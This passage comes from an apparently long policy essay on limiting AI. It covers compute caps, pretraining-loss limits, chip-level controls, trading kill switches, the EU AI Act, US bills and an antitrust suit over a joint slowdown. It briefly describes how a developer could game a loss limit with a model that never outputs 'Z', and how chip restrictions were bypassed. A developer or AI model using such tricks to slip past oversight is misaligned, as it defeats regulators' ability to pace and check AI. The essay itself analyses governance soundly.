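| 1 | 6 × 10²⁷ | 1.7 × 10²⁶ |
| 2 | 3.6 × 10²⁸ | 2.8 × 10²⁵ |
| 3 | 2.2 × 10²⁹ | 4.6 × 10²⁴ |

After about two and a half years, the cap would have to fall below 10²⁵, the level at which Aguirre would only begin to ask for reports. If efficiency improved threefold a year instead of sixfold, that would take just over four years. The sixfold figure is uncertain, and some improvements seem to help mainly in very large training runs, so small developers may gain less than the table implies. But any steady improvement would eventually make a fixed cap ineffective.

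Figures from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, suggest that this has already happened. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that set performance records, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training. If Aguirre's cap had been in force all year, those models could have used ten times as much computation and still complied.

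Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that a training threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs would miss some strong models if used alone, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He also said that relying on it had left the Hugging Face incident outside the scope of existing regulation. He still considers computation an important foundation of AI research.

One alternative is to measure the model instead of the computation. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has suggested limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Under his proposal, developers would not push the loss below an agreed level until they were better at understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

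The score does not reflect anything a model learns later. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that it does not depend on reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns by trial and error to write code or solve problems. Radar Digital reports that three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capability. A limit on loss alone could push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan warns may bring its own safety problems.

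Developers could also cheat. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the example of an otherwise excellent model that never produces the letter Z. It gives zero probability to any text containing a Z, so its loss on ordinary English is infinite and it passes any limit. An auditor would easily catch that trick, but catching subtler ones would require reading the company's code and training data.

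Their other worry also applies to compute caps. While a cap holds, researchers keep finding better methods that they can't fully use. If someone steals those methods, or a government relaxes the cap, much of the postponed progress could arrive at once. Larsen and colleagues still support a limit on loss, because the delay is useful in itself and the rule could improve over time.

### Moving the number

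The obvious reply is to adjust the cap, and lawmakers have already made some thresholds adjustable. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the European Commission can change that number or designate a model below it as posing systemic risk. Anthropic called 10²⁶ a starting point when it supported California's AI safety law, SB 53, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵ for large developers, IT之家 reports. McCandlish expects the lower figure to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals because he believes its training is more efficient than theirs.

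David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects that a cutoff of 10²⁵ FLOPs would raise costs for smaller developers and so favour richer ones. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* adds that this cutoff is about a hundredth of the computation associated with leading models. Anthropic's figures weaken that comparison, since strong models evidently need far less than 10²⁷ FLOPs. The concern about small developers is fair, and it gets stronger each time a regulator lowers the cutoff to keep up with better algorithms. Limiting the rule to large developers, as Anthropic suggests, would partly address this concern.

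Crossing any of these thresholds triggers duties such as testing and reporting but does not bar a developer from going further, whereas Aguirre's ceiling would. Kaplan would rather combine several measures, including a model's final capabilities, its ability to escape monitoring and how much AI contributes to building its successors, with outside evaluators who can see a laboratory's internal work. That would be harder to game than a count of operations, but it depends on judgements that rival governments would find difficult to verify.

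### Limits built into chips

Aguirre also wants part of the enforcement built into chips. A chip could stop working without a current licence, slow down when it exceeds a set rate, or exchange data only with other chips on a permitted list. The list would directly limit coupling, at least inside a data centre.

Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, has sold products that resemble two of these ideas. In 2021 it released graphics cards designed to run at about half speed when they detected software for mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Within weeks the company accidentally published a driver that removed the restriction from one model, and by May 2022 a mining company, NiceHash, had found a way to bypass the restriction completely.

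The other product, Nvidia's H800, resulted from US export controls. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of powerful chips with very fast connections to one another. Nvidia then offered Chinese customers a version of its H100 with the connection speed cut by more than half, and called it the H800. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 of these chips, and arranged the work so that they spent less time waiting for one another's data. The limit slowed the connections but didn't prevent DeepSeek from training a strong model. A year after the original rule, the United States extended its restrictions to the H800.

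Neither case is a fair test of a tamper-resistant licence built into the hardware, which would be much harder to remove than a driver setting. But no major AI chip on sale is known to have a speed limit that a regulator can set, or a list of permitted connections like those campaigners propose.

Chip tracking is closer to use. Nvidia announced in December 2025 that it had built optional software that customers could use to check where their chips were. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in May 2025, would require location checks on exported advanced chips. One method measures how long a signal takes to make the round trip between a server and a chip. A signal travels at most 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds cannot be more than 1,500 kilometres away.

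Knowing a chip's location helps a regulator combat smuggling, but it doesn't reveal what the chip computes or whose agents it serves. Controls on AI chips would also not cover crude programs, like Knight Capital's old code, that run on ordinary processors.

### Fines for missing controls

Financial regulators rely on the firm that connects to the market. The US market access rule of November 2010 requires brokers to keep controls that block orders that exceed a preset credit limit or look like errors. Knight paid $12 million in 2013 in the first case the SEC brought under the rule. The fine was less than 3 percent of what the accident had already cost Knight, so it can't have added much to the firm's incentive to prevent another. The rule probably matters more for firms that haven't had an accident, because the SEC can penalise them for a missing control before one happens.

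An error at Citigroup shows how partial controls perform. On 2 May 2022, a trader in London who meant to sell $58 million of shares typed the figure into the wrong box and created an order for $444 billion. Citigroup's automatic blocks stopped $255 billion of it. The other $189 billion went to a program that began selling it in small pieces and had sold $1.4 billion of shares across Europe before the trader cancelled the order. The trader had received 711 warnings, but they appeared in a pop-up window that showed only the first 18 lines and could be dismissed with one click. UK regulators fined Citigroup £61.6 million in 2024 and criticised the lack of a block that would have rejected the whole order.

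EU rules for automated trading are more specific. Firms must have a kill switch that can cancel all their outstanding orders at once, and must cap the size of orders and the number of messages. They also need a throttle that switches a program off after it has repeated the same strategy a preset number of times. The program then stays off until a designated employee turns it back on. A similar throttle would have stopped the agent in the washing-machine example after a few declines.

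These limits on speed and autonomy have been in force since 2018. They are enforceable because every firm involved has a licence to lose, money to pay a fine and records that an inspector can read. The developer of a free shopping agent may have none of these.

### What AI laws leave out

The EU's AI Act covers far more kinds of owner, but it was not written with agents in mind. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that the Act does not define "agent" and regulates agents like any other AI system. If an agent is built on another company's model, the Act regulates the model and the agent separately, with one set of duties for the model's supplier and another for the agent's provider.

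Those duties are stricter for some uses of an agent than for others. An agent that screens job applicants is high-risk, so its provider must manage risks, keep logs and let a person oversee and stop it. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace. A customer-service agent mainly has to tell people that they are dealing with AI, unless it also affects decisions on matters such as credit or insurance. Fines for most breaches can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover.

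The strict rules probably wouldn't cover the washing-machine purchase. Shopping is not on the list of high-risk uses, and the list explicitly excludes systems for detecting financial fraud, which is what the bank's filter does. Under the Act, high-risk systems should withstand errors arising from their interaction with other systems, but this only requires each provider to protect its own product. It makes nobody responsible for what several compliant products do together. According to Nannini and colleagues, the EU's AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents as of early 2026.

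American proposals have also concentrated on models. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A draft federal bill from Anthropic, which became public in October 2026, would let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion*. Such a threshold seems hard to apply to a cascade among many models that each contributed a small part of the damage.

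In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei (2026) outlines a further law based on five principles. One, which he calls "speed limits", would prevent AI from fully taking over the development of its own successors, but would not restrict how fast a finished agent acts. The other four cover risk assessment, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in AI companies, and the overall pace of progress. None of the five covers how agents with different owners interact after release.

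### Slowing down by agreement

Each company is free to limit itself without waiting for a law, but US competition law may prevent rivals from agreeing on a limit together. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) describes a suit that four AI subscribers filed in California on 18 September on behalf of others like them. Six days earlier, Amodei had called for the industry to slow down together, and the leaders of the other three companies had publicly agreed the same day. The subscribers argue that this was an agreement among competitors that would reduce the value of the services they pay for.

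The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking Congress for rules or an exemption. Amodei had foreseen the difficulty and asked the government for a "narrow waiver" for some safety conversations. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that the work could go ahead without one. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an exemption.

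The suit's allegations are unproven, and they concern the pace of research rather than the speed of agents. Still, the suit gives cautious lawyers a reason to advise against any joint limit that the government has not approved. Rival stock exchanges avoided this problem by adopting their common trading pause through a plan that the SEC approved under powers from Congress. Companies that run AI agents have no equivalent procedure. A marketplace that sets rules for its own members faces less legal risk than competing marketplaces that agree to slow down together.

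### Where a limit would hold today

A regulator or owner who wanted to act now would find the following:

| Limit | Where someone can enforce it now | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Caps on orders and messages, kill switches, market pauses | Licensed trading firms and exchanges | Few outside regulated markets |
| Holds on payments, or caps on attempts for each account | Any bank, for its own customers | Cryptocurrency wallets |
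| Delays, fees and circuit breakers for agents | Within one company, or a marketplace that verifies its members | Agents that meet elsewhere |
| Reporting above a compute threshold | California and the EU | Capable models below the threshold |
| Hard ceiling on computation | Nowhere | No law or treaty, and better algorithms |
| Ceiling on the share of agents that use one model | Nowhere | No authority counts them |

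The last row is the most surprising, because the main obstacle seems to be a lack of effort. A handful of companies supply most of the leading models, and each can count the requests it serves. In finance, EU and UK regulators can already supervise technology suppliers they designate as critical. They could ask those suppliers which banks depend on which models long before anyone agreed on a ceiling.

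The objection is strongest against limits that need every country or every owner to take part. A worldwide compute cap needs rival governments to cooperate, and arms control for autonomous weapons has the further difficulty that the forbidden feature may be a software setting. The objection is much weaker against a limit that one institution can apply to the transactions it handles. A bank that holds large payments for ten minutes doesn't have to find the agent's owner, inspect its chips or know which country it runs in. Such limits protect money and shares better than they protect data, because agents can pass data to one another without going through a bank or an exchange.
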